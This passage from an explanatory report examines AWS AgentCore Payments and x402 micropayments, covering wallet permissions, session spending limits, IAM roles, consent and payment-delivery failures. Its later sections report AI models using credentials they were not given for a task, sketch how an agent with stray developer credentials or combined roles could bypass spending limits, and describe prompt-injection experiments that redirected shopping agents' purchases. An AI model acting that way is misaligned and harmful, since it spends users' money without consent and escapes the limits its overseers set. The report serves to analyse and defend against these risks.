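In practice, x402 payments often share an intermediary too. Registered facilitators submitted nearly all the payments that You and colleagues could decode, and Coinbase handled 92.5% of those. But with x402, a seller can change facilitators without asking its buyers to do anything.

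### Which purchases suit which method

For thousands of cheap calls to the same seller, prepaid credit or a monthly bill is better because the buyer sets it up once and saves on every call. Stablecoins make more sense for a few calls to an unfamiliar seller, even if the fees exceed the price. Ten half-cent calls would cost six cents in fees, but the time needed to open an account is worth more than that.

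The case for stablecoins is strongest for one-off purchases between about ten cents and a few dollars. At $0.006 per payment, the fee is 5% of a 12-cent purchase, while a card fee at Stripe's standard rate doesn't fall to 5% until the purchase reaches about $14. AWS's financial firm fits this range, since its data typically costs between $0.10 and $3.00 per call.

Stablecoins remain cheaper for larger purchases, because gas doesn't rise with the price. On a $150 hotel room, the seller would pay about $4.65 in standard card fees. O'Grady and Policharla suggest that cards may still be preferable here because card networks protect buyers against fraud and theft. That protection is worth little on a half-cent call, where a dispute would cost far more than the payment, but it could easily be worth $4.65 on the room. AWS seems to have reached a similar conclusion. Its shopping extension uses Stripe,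 PayPal and Amazon Pay, and the merchant pays the provider's usual processing fee.

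## Wallets, keys and spending limits

An agent has authority to spend if the software running it can get a valid signature from someone's wallet. With AgentCore Payments, this authority starts with the user, whose money is in the wallet, and passes to the agent through the wallet provider, the developer and AWS. An agent can have this authority even if the user hasn't consented to a particular purchase.

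### How an agent gets authority to spend

Before an agent can pay, the developer has to create four things in AgentCore:

| | What it is | Typical number |
|---|---|---|
| Payment manager | The top-level record, which sets how callers must identify themselves | One per application |
| Payment connector | The link between the manager and the developer's Coinbase or Privy account | One per wallet provider |
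| Payment instrument | A user's wallet on one type of blockchain | One or two per user |
| Payment session | A period in which the agent may pay, with an expiry time and an optional spending limit | One per task |

The developer's software creates the wallet, but every payment fails until the user funds the wallet and gives the agent permission to sign, according to AWS's *Fund the wallet and grant agent permissions*.

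The agent takes no part in either step. The user enters any card details on a page that the wallet provider runs and the agent can't reach. A hijacked agent therefore can't give away the card number, according to AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*. This also keeps the developer's systems outside the card industry's security rules for handling card numbers.

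The developer needs credentials to send instructions to the wallet provider. Coinbase issues an API key and a "wallet secret", while Privy issues an app secret and a private authorization key. These credentials are the most dangerous items in the arrangement, because anyone holding them can get signatures from the wallet of every user who has granted permission. AgentCore Identity, the platform's credential manager, keeps them encrypted in a vault. For each payment, AgentCore Payments gets a token that works only for that operation and uses it to request the signature from Coinbase or Privy.

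The agent receives only a session identifier and a wallet identifier. A stranger who learned both couldn't spend anything without permission from the developer's AWS account to call ProcessPayment.

### Who controls the wallet

AWS calls these wallets "self-custodial", which normally means that the owner holds the keys. But AWS says in one part of its post that the user holds the keys and in another that the wallet provider does. Privy explains more clearly that the user owns the wallet and AgentCore is an authorized signer that the user can remove. In practice, the user relies on Coinbase or Privy to keep the keys safe and to sign when asked, but can withdraw the money at any time. AWS says it does not have custody of the wallets, funds or keys.

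The two providers differ mainly in how much work they leave to the developer and how long the user's permission lasts:

| | Coinbase | Privy |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's credentials | Quick Create, or copied by hand | Copied by hand |
| Where the user funds the wallet and gives permission | Coinbase's WalletHub site, or a page the developer runs | A page the developer runs |
| What the permission covers | The wallets the user selects | The user's Ethereum-type and Solana wallets |
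| How long it lasts | 7, 30, 60 or 90 days (30 by default) | Until someone revokes it |

The expiry date makes Coinbase safer for forgetful users. Suppose someone tries a research agent in January, leaves $20 in the wallet and never uses the agent again. Coinbase's permission would end by April. Privy's would still be active in December, so anyone who stole the developer's credentials that month could spend the $20.

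However, an agent that buys market data every night would stop working after 30 days under Coinbase's default unless the user renewed the permission. A developer who wants to avoid these interruptions may prefer Privy, but could reasonably remind users from time to time that the permission is still active.

Users of either wallet can revoke permission early. With Coinbase, the developer can too, according to Coinbase's *Delegated Signing*. Revocation stops new signatures but presumably doesn't cancel a payment proof the agent has already sent, so the seller could still collect that payment until the proof expires, usually within a few minutes.

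#### What the permission allows

Coinbase's permission is much broader than an agent needs to buy data. While it is active, the developer's server can send USDC from the user's wallet to any address, even when the user is offline. The user chooses which wallets the permission covers and when it ends, but does not set a maximum amount. In its post on guardrails, AWS calls this permission "Coinbase Spend Permissions", a name that may lead users to expect a spending cap.

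The developer can use this permission without going through AgentCore. Coinbase's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says the credentials stored for AgentCore also work with Coinbase's software, which can check balances and send money. AWS can't apply a session limit to a transfer made outside AgentCore.

If a user puts $50 in the wallet and the developer sets a session limit of $5, the agent can spend up to $5 in that session, while the developer can move all $50. The limit caps how much the user can lose to the agent's mistakes in a session, but the user still has to trust the developer with the whole balance.

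### The three-phase budget check

A spending limit is harder to enforce when an agent makes several purchases at once. Suppose a session has $10 left, and the agent requests a $6 report and a $5 report at the same time. A simple program might check the balance for each request, find $10 both times and approve both, letting the agent spend $11.

AgentCore Payments avoids this by setting the money aside before it asks for a signature. AWS describes three phases:

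1. **Reserve.** The service checks the remaining budget and deducts the price in a single step that no other request can interrupt.
2. **Pay.** It asks Coinbase or Privy to sign the payment.
3. **Commit or roll back.** If the provider signs, the deduction becomes final. If signing fails, the service returns the money to the budget.

The two approaches would handle the same requests as follows:

| | Simple check | Three-phase check |
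|---|---|---|
| $6 request arrives | Finds $10 and approves | Reserves $6, leaving $4 |
| $5 request arrives | Also finds $10 and approves | Finds $4 and refuses |
| Total approved | $11 | $6 |

If the $5 request arrived first, the service would reserve $5 and refuse the $6 request. The agent can't exceed the limit in either case, but the report it gets may depend on which request arrives a few milliseconds earlier.

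The check can also refuse a purchase that the budget could have covered. Suppose the service reserves $6 of the $10 budget, refuses the $5 request, and then fails to get a signature for the $6 payment. The full $10 is available again, but the agent would have to repeat its request for the $5 report. This is a good trade, since a refused purchase is easier to fix than an overspent budget.

In the ordinary case, the budget covers everything the agent needs to buy. AWS's research agent has a $10 budget and buys a $0.50 query, a $1.20 report and a $0.80 dataset, which leaves $7.50. The order of the purchases makes no difference, because the budget is four times their total.

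With a budget of $2.00, the agent could buy any two of the three sources but not all three. It might spend $1.70 on the financial data and the supply chain report and then be unable to afford the benchmarks it was supposed to compare them with. The limit would have worked correctly, but the analyst would have paid $1.70 for an incomplete answer. The agent could avoid this by adding up the prices first, and AWS's integrations let agents look up their remaining budget.

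A $10 limit is too high. After the agent has bought everything it needs, it can still waste $7.50 if it misunderstands the task or a malicious page misleads it. AWS recommends starting with a small budget and raising it as the agent proves reliable.

### Where the spending limit falls short

The three-phase check enforces a session's limit well, but the developer decides whether to set a limit, how high to set it, and how many sessions to open.

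#### The limit is optional

Every session must have an expiry time, but AWS's *PaymentSession* lists the spending limit as optional. Without a limit, the agent can keep paying until the session expires or the wallet is empty. A developer might leave out the limit in a test and forget to add it before real users arrive.

AWS's *SessionLimits* contains only one setting, the maximum amount for the whole session. With a $10 limit, an agent can therefore spend the full $10 on one purchase from a seller the user doesn't know. According to Privy's guide, there are also no lists of approved recipients.

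AWS suggests routing paid tools through AgentCore Gateway, where developers can write rules about which agents may call which tools and with what inputs. A rule could let an agent query a financial database but not order hotel rooms.

AWS's integration with LangGraph, a framework for building agents, can also restrict automatic payments to tools the developer lists. Without a list, any tool can trigger a payment. The sample list in AWS's *Framework integrations for AgentCore payments* includes "http_request" and "web_fetch", general tools for contacting websites, so it would do little to limit which sellers the agent can pay.

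#### Many small sessions add up

Each new session starts with its own budget. If the developer turns the option on, the LangGraph integration opens sessions automatically, with a default limit of $5 and a lifetime of 60 minutes. AWS's command-line tool has a similar option, "--auto-session", which AWS's *Create a payment session* recommends as a way to avoid creating sessions by hand.

An agent that spent its full $5 limit in each of 24 consecutive one-hour sessions would spend $120 in a day, or $3,600 in 30 days, without exceeding the limit in any session. Running several agents at the same time would increase the total. For example, 200 agents with one $5 session each could spend $1,000.

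The total could rise even faster if the developer's software opened a new session whenever the old budget ran out, without waiting for the hour to end. AWS's troubleshooting advice for the error "Session expired or budget exceeded" is to create a session with a longer expiry or a higher limit. A person could reasonably do this after checking what the agent bought, but if a program did it automatically, there would be no effective limit on the agent's spending.

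In its technical post, AWS says that developers need to limit spending "at the session level or user level", but the service provides only the session limit. A developer who promises users a maximum of $50 a month has to add up the spending across each user's sessions and stop opening new ones when the total reaches $50. Developers can get the figures from AWS's logs and metrics, and can set an alarm for unusually fast spending. The alarm doesn't block payments, so a person or program has to respond to it.

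The wallet's balance is the simplest limit on total spending. The agent can't add money from the user's card, so a user who deposits only $50 can't lose more than that, however many sessions the software opens. This limit also covers transfers that the developer makes outside AgentCore. It is crude, but users can set it without relying on the developer.

#### A signed payment may never settle

A payment reduces the session's budget when it is signed, but reduces the wallet's balance only when it settles. Suppose an agent with $10 left in its budget signs for a $6 report, but the seller's server crashes and never collects the money. The authorization expires and the $6 stays in the wallet. AWS describes returning money to the budget when signing fails, but not when settlement fails, so the budget probably stays at $4.

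In this case, the limit is stricter than it needs to be. The agent can't overspend, but it might have to abandon a task that the user has enough money to finish. If the agent tries another seller at the same price, the service will refuse the payment even though the wallet has the funds. A developer could open another session to cover the shortfall, but should first check on the blockchain that the original payment didn't settle.

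The "upto" scheme may have a similar effect. When an agent signs for a maximum of $0.10, AgentCore has to reserve the full amount. If the seller takes only $0.04, AgentCore might not return the other $0.06 to the session. A thousand such calls would then use up $100 of the budget for $40 of actual spending.

### Who can open a session

An agent that could open its own sessions could give itself a budget as large as the wallet could cover. AWS's permission system, Identity and Access Management (IAM), can prevent this. A developer defines "roles", each with a list of allowed actions, and a program can perform only the actions on its role's list.

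AWS's *IAM roles for AgentCore payments* recommends separate roles for opening sessions and making payments:

| Role | Can open a session | Can make a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | No | No |
| Management | Yes | No, explicitly denied |
| Payment execution | No | Yes |
| Service role, which retrieves credentials | No | No |

The agent should have the "ProcessPayment" permission but not "CreatePaymentSession". The recommended payment role also lets the agent look up its session, wallet and balance, but not change the budget. The management role, meant for ordinary code or a person, can create and delete sessions but is explicitly denied ProcessPayment. In IAM, an explicit denial overrides any permission to pay that the developer later adds by mistake.

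In its post on guardrails, AWS claims that "no single role can both raise a budget and spend against it". This is true of the roles it recommends, but developers can create roles that do both. AWS warns against this in its setup instructions, because the agent could then bypass its spending limit by opening a session with a higher one.

Separate roles also don't help if the agent can switch to the management role. AWS's standard configuration lets any identity in the developer's account that has permission take on that role. The developer has to make sure the agent's identity lacks this permission.

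#### When convenience gets in the way

These roles ended up combined in an early version of AWS's own command-line tool. In *feat(payments): add AgentCore Payments as first-class CLI resource*, the contributor aidandaly24 (2026) found that the standard payment plugin failed on its first purchase because the agent's role didn't have permission to look up the wallet. The contributor's fix gave the role seven permissions, including both CreatePaymentSession and ProcessPayment.

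The permission to open sessions was there so that "--auto-session" would work without a separate management role. A code comment noted that this departed from AWS's recommended roles and suggested narrowing the permissions after changes to the plugin. After the fix, an automated security review by Claude reported no high-confidence findings.

The change was still awaiting approval in May 2026, so it doesn't show how the finished tool works. AWS has since released the automatic session option and added the wallet lookup to its recommended payment role. Developers who use the option should still check their agent's permissions.

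The LangGraph integration runs alongside the agent and, when automatic sessions are on, both opens sessions and makes payments. The agent's role presumably needs permission to do both, unless the developer sets up separate credentials for each.

AWS's integrations give the language model tools for looking up wallets, balances and sessions, but none for opening a session. This provides some protection, but many agents can also write and run code, and an agent that did so with the combined permissions could call CreatePaymentSession directly. Developers should therefore rely on the role's permissions, rather than the list of tools, to stop agents from opening sessions.

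### How to turn off automatic payment

A developer can turn off automatic payment in the Strands Agents and LangGraph integrations by setting "auto_payment=False". The LangGraph integration then passes the seller's payment request to the agent without paying. The application can show a person the price and call ProcessPayment if the person approves.

Asking the user to approve each of a thousand half-cent calls would defeat the purpose of letting an agent pay. An application could make purchases of up to $1 without asking and request approval for anything more expensive. This would add the per-purchase limit that sessions lack, as long as the application also watched for sellers splitting a large charge into many small ones.

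Turning off automatic payment doesn't remove the agent's permission to pay. If the agent's role still includes ProcessPayment, other code running under that role can make a payment. To withdraw the authority completely, the developer has to remove ProcessPayment from the role, or the user has to revoke the wallet provider's permission to sign.

### Could agents acquire resources nobody intended?

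Some people worry that an AI system with a wallet could use it to gain money, computing power or other resources that nobody meant it to have. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Money, computing power and information are useful for almost any goal, so a capable agent often has a reason to get more of them. AI researchers call this idea instrumental convergence.
2. A funded wallet lets an agent act on that reason, because it can buy from a seller it has just found without opening an account or asking a person.
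3. The things for sale include resources that AI systems can use to do more. AWS's own examples include storage, computing power and the use of other AI models.
4. Developers can't be sure that an agent will spend money only for the purposes they had in mind.
5. People may not notice the purchases, because agents can make thousands of them at a fraction of a cent each.
6. Therefore, some agents will acquire resources that nobody intended them to have.

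The fourth premise has the best support. AWS accepts that a model might misread a response as authorization to spend, or pay twice because of an unexpected retry. Tests in 2025 and 2026 also found AI models using credentials they had not been given for the task, at rates that varied widely between models. The models often seemed to be taking a shortcut to finish their assigned work. This is worrying in a system that handles money, but it is weaker evidence that the models were seeking resources for their own sake.

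The first premise is less certain in practice, because an agent might have a reason to gather resources and never act on it, especially if its task is short. If the research agent bought five nearly identical reports, poor judgment would be the most likely explanation. The conclusion can still be true in a milder form, since the analyst didn't intend to pay for four useless reports, but the problem is then more about waste than about an AI system gaining power.

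A wallet also adds less for some agents than the second premise implies. An agent with permission to start servers in its developer's AWS account can already add far more than $10 of computing to the monthly bill. A wallet makes more difference to an agent that otherwise has no way to spend money.

#### The case that the design limits the danger

AWS's main reply is that AgentCore Payments limits what any agent can spend, whatever its goals are. The budget check runs outside the language model, so a malicious instruction to the model can't raise the limit. With the recommended roles, the agent can't extend its session or open another, and it never receives the wallet's credentials. The service also records each payment, which helps with the fifth premise if somebody checks the records.

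The spending limit caps how much money the agent can waste or misuse. After the research agent has bought its three sources, it has at most $7.50 left to spend in that session. If it tried to rent $100 of computing power, the service would not sign the payment.

The session limit is less effective at controlling what an agent buys. It treats computing power the same as weather forecasts, although a budget that is safe for forecasts may not be safe for computing power. At half a cent each, $7.50 would pay for 1,500 calls to another AI model, and a server that an agent rented during a session might keep running after the session expired. These are still small resources, but a developer worried about them would do better to restrict the tools that can buy computing power than to lower the budget by a few dollars.

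The reply also depends on the agent staying within AgentCore, and the tests of models with stray credentials suggest that it might not. If an agent obtained the developer's Coinbase credentials, it could send money directly, bypassing the session limit. The same credentials cover every user with an active permission, so if a thousand such users each had $20 in their wallets, the agent could take up to $20,000.

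Keeping the credentials in a vault makes this much less likely, but the developer may have left copies elsewhere. Developers who follow Privy's setup instructions or AWS's instructions for self-hosted wallet pages put secrets in local files. While working on the command-line tool, aidandaly24 found that deploying some projects could upload such a file with the agent's code, and changed the tool to exclude these files. Coinbase's Quick Create reduces the risk because the developer doesn't have to copy any keys.

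AgentCore Payments can keep an agent's unintended purchases small if the developer sets a spending limit, prevents the agent from opening sessions and leaves no spare credentials within its reach. If the developer takes none of these precautions, a capable agent could empty every wallet it has permission to use. Users can reduce the risk further by keeping little money in the wallet.

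## Consent to a particular purchase

When an analyst agrees to a $10 limit for a research agent, they give it permission to spend up to that amount, but they don't consent to the purchase of a particular report from a particular seller. AgentCore Payments checks only the spending permission before it requests a signature.

Permission to spend money can include consent to individual purchases, since delegation would be pointless if every choice needed new approval. But that consent has limits that people rarely spell out. Someone who gives a colleague $10 for lunch has agreed in advance to a disappointing sandwich, but not to two identical sandwiches or a raffle ticket that a stranger outside the shop talked the colleague into buying.

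A rough test is whether the user would have agreed to the purchase if they had known the relevant facts just before the payment.

### Three bad purchases within a $10 budget

The three sources that AWS's research agent needs cost $2.50 in total. Its budget is $10, so it could spend the other $7.50 on things the analyst didn't want.

**The agent pays twice for the same report.** Suppose the agent buys the $1.20 supply chain report, loses track of the purchase during a long task and buys the report again. The session total is now $3.70. Both payments have valid signatures and different nonces, so they look like two ordinary purchases on the blockchain.

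AWS's sample code for making a payment includes a "client token", a random identifier for the call. AWS services generally use these tokens to recognize repeated calls, so a retry after a network fault shouldn't create a second payment if the software sends the same token again. But the samples generate a new token each time they run, and an agent that decides again to buy the report would also get a new one. A developer could block second payments to the same web address, though this would also stop legitimate ones, such as when an agent checks a share price at 9:00 and again at 9:05.

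**The agent pays for a worthless service with a convincing description.** A seller advertises detailed supply chain analytics for $1.20 and returns a page of free public figures. This is the hardest of the three cases because the analyst would have approved the purchase based on the description and objected only after reading the report.

**The agent buys something because of text on a web page.** While reading a free article, the agent finds text telling AI agents that they need a $5 "verification report" before they can rely on any benchmark. It buys one, which raises the session total to $7.50. This is prompt injection, in which an agent treats text it was only supposed to read as an instruction.

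### How agents choose among honest sellers

An agent can also choose badly when nobody is trying to mislead it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mainly by Microsoft researchers, in which customers' agents deal with agents that represent restaurants or contractors. The customers and businesses are all invented, and the larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

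One customer wants a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent can search for restaurants, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay for one. The researchers score each purchase as follows:

score = (value of the order × fit) − price

The value is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. If flautas cost $11 on average, the right order at $10 scores $12, while an $8 order from a restaurant without live music scores −$8. The rule is strict, since most people would still enjoy the flautas somewhat without live music, but it distinguishes staying within a budget from buying what the customer asked for.

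When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total score. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, but the commercial models still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignoring the other requirements.

When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total score fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

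The agents also usually accepted the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and market. GPT-4.1 was the least biased, but in the contractor market it still took the first offer 60% of the time and the third only 13.3%. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. A business in such a market could gain more from replying quickly than from lowering its price.

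The bias could be at least as strong in x402 purchases. A seller's 402 reply is an offer, and AWS's plugin accepts it automatically by default. An analyst who asks for industry benchmarks probably assumes that the agent will compare a few suppliers, but the payment process doesn't require this.

The tests used 2025 models in a market with invented data, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to what a current agent would do with real sellers. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of the tested models at resisting deception and among the worst at waiting for a second offer, so progress on one problem evidently doesn't guarantee progress on the other.

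### Sellers that describe themselves well

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses lie in their descriptions, using fake awards, invented popularity and scare stories about competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. Two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid more to businesses that claimed fake awards or popularity.

This is encouraging, but the seller of a worthless data service can avoid exaggerated claims and still publish a sober description, a sensible price and tidy documentation. The agent usually can't inspect a report before buying it, because a seller that showed the whole report would have nothing left to sell. A more capable model can spot an implausible claim, but its extra capability doesn't help it spot a plausible false one. Description quality is even one of the criteria for AWS's curated catalogue.

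Another approach is to check the seller. AWS's *How t54 built a trust layer with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* describes a product from t54 that scores sellers before agents pay them. The overall risk score combines the payment address's history, the seller's web page and social media presence, and whether the seller's API is working. If the score is too low, ordinary code blocks the payment, so no one can get around the block by manipulating the language model.

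A check like this should catch many scammers, including sellers with a new address and a copied website. It would be less effective against an established seller that has a working API but sells poor reports. It also can't detect whether the agent already has the report.

### Instructions hidden in a product description

In the same simulated market, some businesses wrote instructions to the customer's agent into their descriptions. One version told the agent to choose that business, and a stronger one was disguised as an emergency warning about the business's competitors. When the agent ran on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-4B, these attacks often redirected every payment to the attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat vulnerable to the stronger version in the restaurant market.

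A second experiment tested prompt injection against a system designed to prove consent. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025, after developing it with more than 60 organizations, including Mastercard and PayPal. AP2 uses digitally signed statements called mandates:

- The **intent mandate** states what the user wants.
- The **cart mandate** states the exact item, price and shipping details.
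- The **payment mandate** authorizes the payment to the merchant.

If anyone changes a mandate after the user signs it, the signature no longer matches. An x402 signature on its own covers the amount and the payee but not the item, so a cart mandate is much better evidence of what the user agreed to buy.

For *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built a shopping system that follows AP2's process for a user who is present to approve each step. All four of its agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In every ranking trial, the user asked for a new pair of outdoor basketball shoes.

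With honest product descriptions, the system ranked suitable products first in ten trials, apart from a minor malfunction in one of them. The researchers then planted instructions in one product's description, and that product came first in all ten trials. In six of these, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's preferences, such as a preferred brand. In the other four, the product partly matched the request, so the planted text's influence was harder to judge.

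The mandates stayed valid throughout. AP2 protects the terms of a purchase once the user has signed them, and the attack took place earlier, while the agent was deciding what to offer.

An attack that works about 90% of the time could easily succeed in ten out of ten trials, and the experiment covers only one model and one shopping request. Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted manipulation better in parts of Bansal and colleagues' market. The 100% figure is a poor guide to how often such attacks would succeed elsewhere, but it shows that a choice can be manipulated even when the signatures are valid.

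The experiment measured which shoes came first, not whether anyone would have bought them. A user who had asked for another brand might well have noticed the mistake and refused to sign. The four less obvious cases are more worrying, because a user who saw roughly suitable shoes at an acceptable price would have had little reason to object.

### What the remedies prove

Developers and payment companies have several ways to get better evidence of consent:

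| Remedy | What it shows | Cost in autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each purchase | Someone saw the item and price and agreed | High, because the agent has to wait |
| The user signs mandates | The terms the user agreed to, unaltered | High if the user signs every cart, lower if they sign conditions in advance |
| A card network identifies the agent | Who is behind the agent and what it may spend | Low for recognized agents, but others may be unable to buy |
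| Software checks each payment | The purchase met rules chosen beforehand | Low, apart from refused purchases and a short delay |

#### Human approval

Approval works best when the purchase looks odd. An analyst who saw a request to buy a $5 "verification report" would probably ask what it was for. The duplicate purchase is easier to miss, because "Pay $1.20 for a supply chain report?" looks as reasonable the second time as the first. To catch it, the analyst would need the request to mention the earlier purchase. With the worthless service, the analyst reads the same convincing description as the agent and may well make the same mistake.

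Frequent requests also make approval less meaningful. Someone who has approved 50 sensible purchases in an hour is unlikely to read the 51st carefully.

#### Signed mandates

AP2 can also handle purchases made while the user is away. In advance, the user signs an intent mandate that sets conditions such as a maximum price, and the agent completes the purchase when it finds something that meets them.

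With more specific conditions, the signature proves more, but the agent can decide less. "Basketball shoes under $120" would let the agent choose the product from the experiment again if it were below that price. Naming the brand, model and size would rule out most substitutes, but the user would have done most of the shopping. Software can easily check a price or a size, but whether shoes are good for outdoor use is a matter of judgment. Leaving that judgment to the same language model would bring back the original weakness.

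Debi and colleagues recommend filtering what the agent reads and checking sensitive actions outside the model. They recommend the checks partly because, in another test, a malicious user got the system to reveal other customers' stored data in two of ten trials.

#### Card-network schemes

Card networks have focused on identifying the agent. Hasmord's *Check IDs Before Checking Out*, a company blog post from September 2026, cites Mastercard's Agent Connect and a "Know Your Agent" framework from Visa, Mastercard and Ant. It says the question for merchants is who sent the agent, what its budget is, and whether they can prove that a person approved the charge.

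Identification helps a shop distinguish a customer's agent from an unknown bot using a stolen card. It does little about the three bad purchases, all of which a genuine agent made with permission. To help with those, a scheme would also have to carry evidence of what the user approved.

AWS had worked with Visa before it launched AgentCore Payments. In December 2025, AWS published sample travel and shopping assistants that combined AgentCore with Visa Intelligent Commerce, the card network's program for purchases by agents.

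The number of competing protocols is another difficulty. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single protocol to win, because probably none will. Until merchants support several protocols, an agent could present good evidence of consent in a format the merchant can't read.

#### Automated checks

Software can approve a purchase much faster than a person. AWS's *Pay with confidence* (2026) describes a Solv Labs system that combines AgentCore Payments, Automated Reasoning Checks (AWS's tool for testing statements against formal rules) and an isolated computing environment that attests to each transaction. Approval, policy checks and settlement together take less than four seconds, and each payment leaves an audit trail.

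Such a record can show that a payment complied with a company's rules. Whether that amounts to consent depends on the rules. A rule such as "Buy only market data, and never pay more than $2 for a report" would stop the $5 purchase, but it would allow both copies of the $1.20 report and the page of public figures.

### The November checkout extension

On November 29, 2026, AWS extended AgentCore Payments to ordinary shops, letting agents check out through Stripe, PayPal and Amazon Pay. The user has to approve the exact items and the total before the payment goes through. The service keeps an approval record that the agent can't alter, and the agent never receives the card details.

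Suppose a user asks for outdoor basketball shoes, the agent finds a pair for $95 including shipping, and the user approves that pair at that total. If the agent then tried to add $20 socks, the order would no longer match the approval. The approval therefore works as a limit on a single purchase, which payment sessions don't have. Because it covers only those exact items, it also prevents the agent from spending the same $95 on headphones, which a budget can't do.

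The record matters if the user and the shop later disagree. The agent's account would be weak evidence, because a model that chose the wrong shoes might also describe the conversation wrongly. A separate record can show whether the user approved the $95 pair or a $195 one. The items and total on the approval page should come from the merchant, because the record would be less useful if the page relied on the agent's summary of the order.

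When the agent has no access to card details, as with wallet top-ups, it can't reveal them even if planted text misleads it. Debi and colleagues' test of stored customer data is a good reason to use this design.

The user still sees only the purchase the agent has prepared. If the agent took the first offer and ignored a better one, the approval page would show the correct shoes at the correct total, and the user would probably accept. The extension gives good evidence that the user agreed to the purchase, but much weaker evidence that the agent found a good offer.

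Shopify had taken a similar approach a month earlier. According to EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* (2026), compatible agents can search a catalogue of more than a billion products and prepare a purchase, but the buyer controls the checkout.

### Why AWS requires approval for shoes but not for data

The simplest reason not to have a person approve each payment is the cost of their time. AWS says t54's product has handled more than 20 million payments of $0.001 to $0.01 each without a person approving any of them. At five seconds each, approving 20 million payments would take almost 28,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. The payments would total at most $200,000, so reviewers paid more than about $7 an hour would cost more than the purchases.

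Shopping is different because one decision usually covers a much larger sum. Spending five seconds checking a $95 order is worthwhile if it avoids buying the wrong shoes. Shops can also lose more from a mistaken order, since they may have to take back goods or deal with a disputed card payment.

AWS anticipated this difference in its May launch post, saying that a move into broader commerce would require "stronger buyer intent verification". For micropayments, it relied on the user's permission to use the wallet and the session's spending limit.

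But whether AWS requires the customer's approval depends on the payment route, which only roughly matches price. The clearest exception is Travala, whose customers book hotels through AgentCore Payments. AWS quotes Travala's chief executive praising the service's "built-in payment limits", which cap the cost of a booking but don't show that the customer chose that room. Travala's customers presumably confirm the room in the chat, but the wallet service doesn't require them to, so a $150 room can go through without the approval that AWS requires for a $10 pair of socks at an ordinary checkout.

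The day after AWS announced the extension, Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software* that the company's software store no longer required a human to make the purchase. Someone may still approve it, since many companies have their own rules about who signs off on software. But the change suggests that AWS considers approval at checkout suited to consumer shopping rather than required for every large purchase by an agent.

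Developers who use the wallet can ask for approval themselves, without doing so for every call. The research agent could look up the prices of its three sources and ask the analyst to approve the whole list for $2.50. The developer's software would then pay each listed seller once, up to the listed price, and ask again about anything else. This would stop the purchases of the second copy of the supply chain report and the $5 "verification report", while interrupting the analyst once. If one of the three approved sources turned out to be worthless, the analyst would still lose the money paid for it.

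## When payment and delivery come apart

In a fair exchange, the seller gets paid if and only if the buyer receives the product or service. Two people trading cash for a newspaper come close to this because each can hold on until the other lets go, but an agent and a web server can't do that. Under x402, the seller does the work before it has the money, and the buyer pays before it has the result.

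The facilitator's check, meant to reassure the seller in the meantime, shows only that the payment could go through at that moment. It doesn't hold the buyer's money. By the time the seller asks for settlement, the authorization may have expired or the buyer may have spent the balance on something else. Card payments also separate the check from the transfer, but *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a card issuer places a hold that guarantees the shop's money for a while.

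The blockchain also doesn't record whether the buyer received what it paid for. If the research agent pays $1.20 for a supply chain report, the ledger shows $1.20 moving to the seller's address, whether or not the seller's server crashed before sending the report. Nobody can reverse the payment once it settles, so the buyer gets a refund only if the seller chooses to send one.

### Five properties of a safe payment

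The most detailed study of these failures is by Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, a different paper from the gas study by Ling, Zhou and colleagues. It sets out five properties that a safe payment needs:

- **Payment integrity:** every delivery has a confirmed payment from the buyer to the seller.
- **Value consistency:** the payment covers the price.
- **Context binding:** the authorization works only for the item the buyer agreed to pay for.
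- **Authorization uniqueness:** one authorization pays for one request, even if many requests carry it.
- **Execution conservation:** the seller starts costly work only after the payment has settled or the buyer's money is locked.

x402's normal sequence doesn't meet the last condition. That hardly matters for a database lookup that costs almost nothing to run, but it matters a good deal for an AI answer that costs several cents.

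None of the five properties requires the seller to deliver after taking the money, so a system could have all five and still cover only the payment side of a fair exchange.

### What the tests found

Ling and colleagues tested four ways in which a buyer could get more than it paid for:

| Failure | Result | System tested | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller accepts a payment for a different item at the same price | 100 of 100 rounds | A test seller | Seller, though it still gets the price |
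| One payment buys two deliveries | 3 of 50 rounds (6%) | Coinbase's facilitator, with the researchers' own seller | Seller |
| The buyer uses more than its upto allowance covers | 97.76% of delivered value unpaid | A Thirdweb AI service | Seller |
| The seller delivers faster than it can settle | 86.95% of delivered value unpaid | The same Thirdweb service | Seller |

#### Paying for one item and getting another

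Because an x402 signature doesn't identify the item, a payment for one $1.20 report can also work for another $1.20 report from the same seller. The seller's software has to compare the payment with the request. Ling and colleagues examined Coinbase's four official x402 software kits (TypeScript, Python, Java and Go) and found none did this reliably.

The seller still receives $1.20, so it may lose nothing if the reports are interchangeable. The harm comes when two items have the same price but different access rules. For example, a buyer could pay for a report that anyone may read and receive one that the seller meant only for approved customers.

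In June 2026, 331 of the 868 hosts in Coinbase's catalogue offered several items at the same price. These sellers might be exposed, but the count isn't evidence that any buyer had taken advantage of them.

#### Paying once and getting several deliveries

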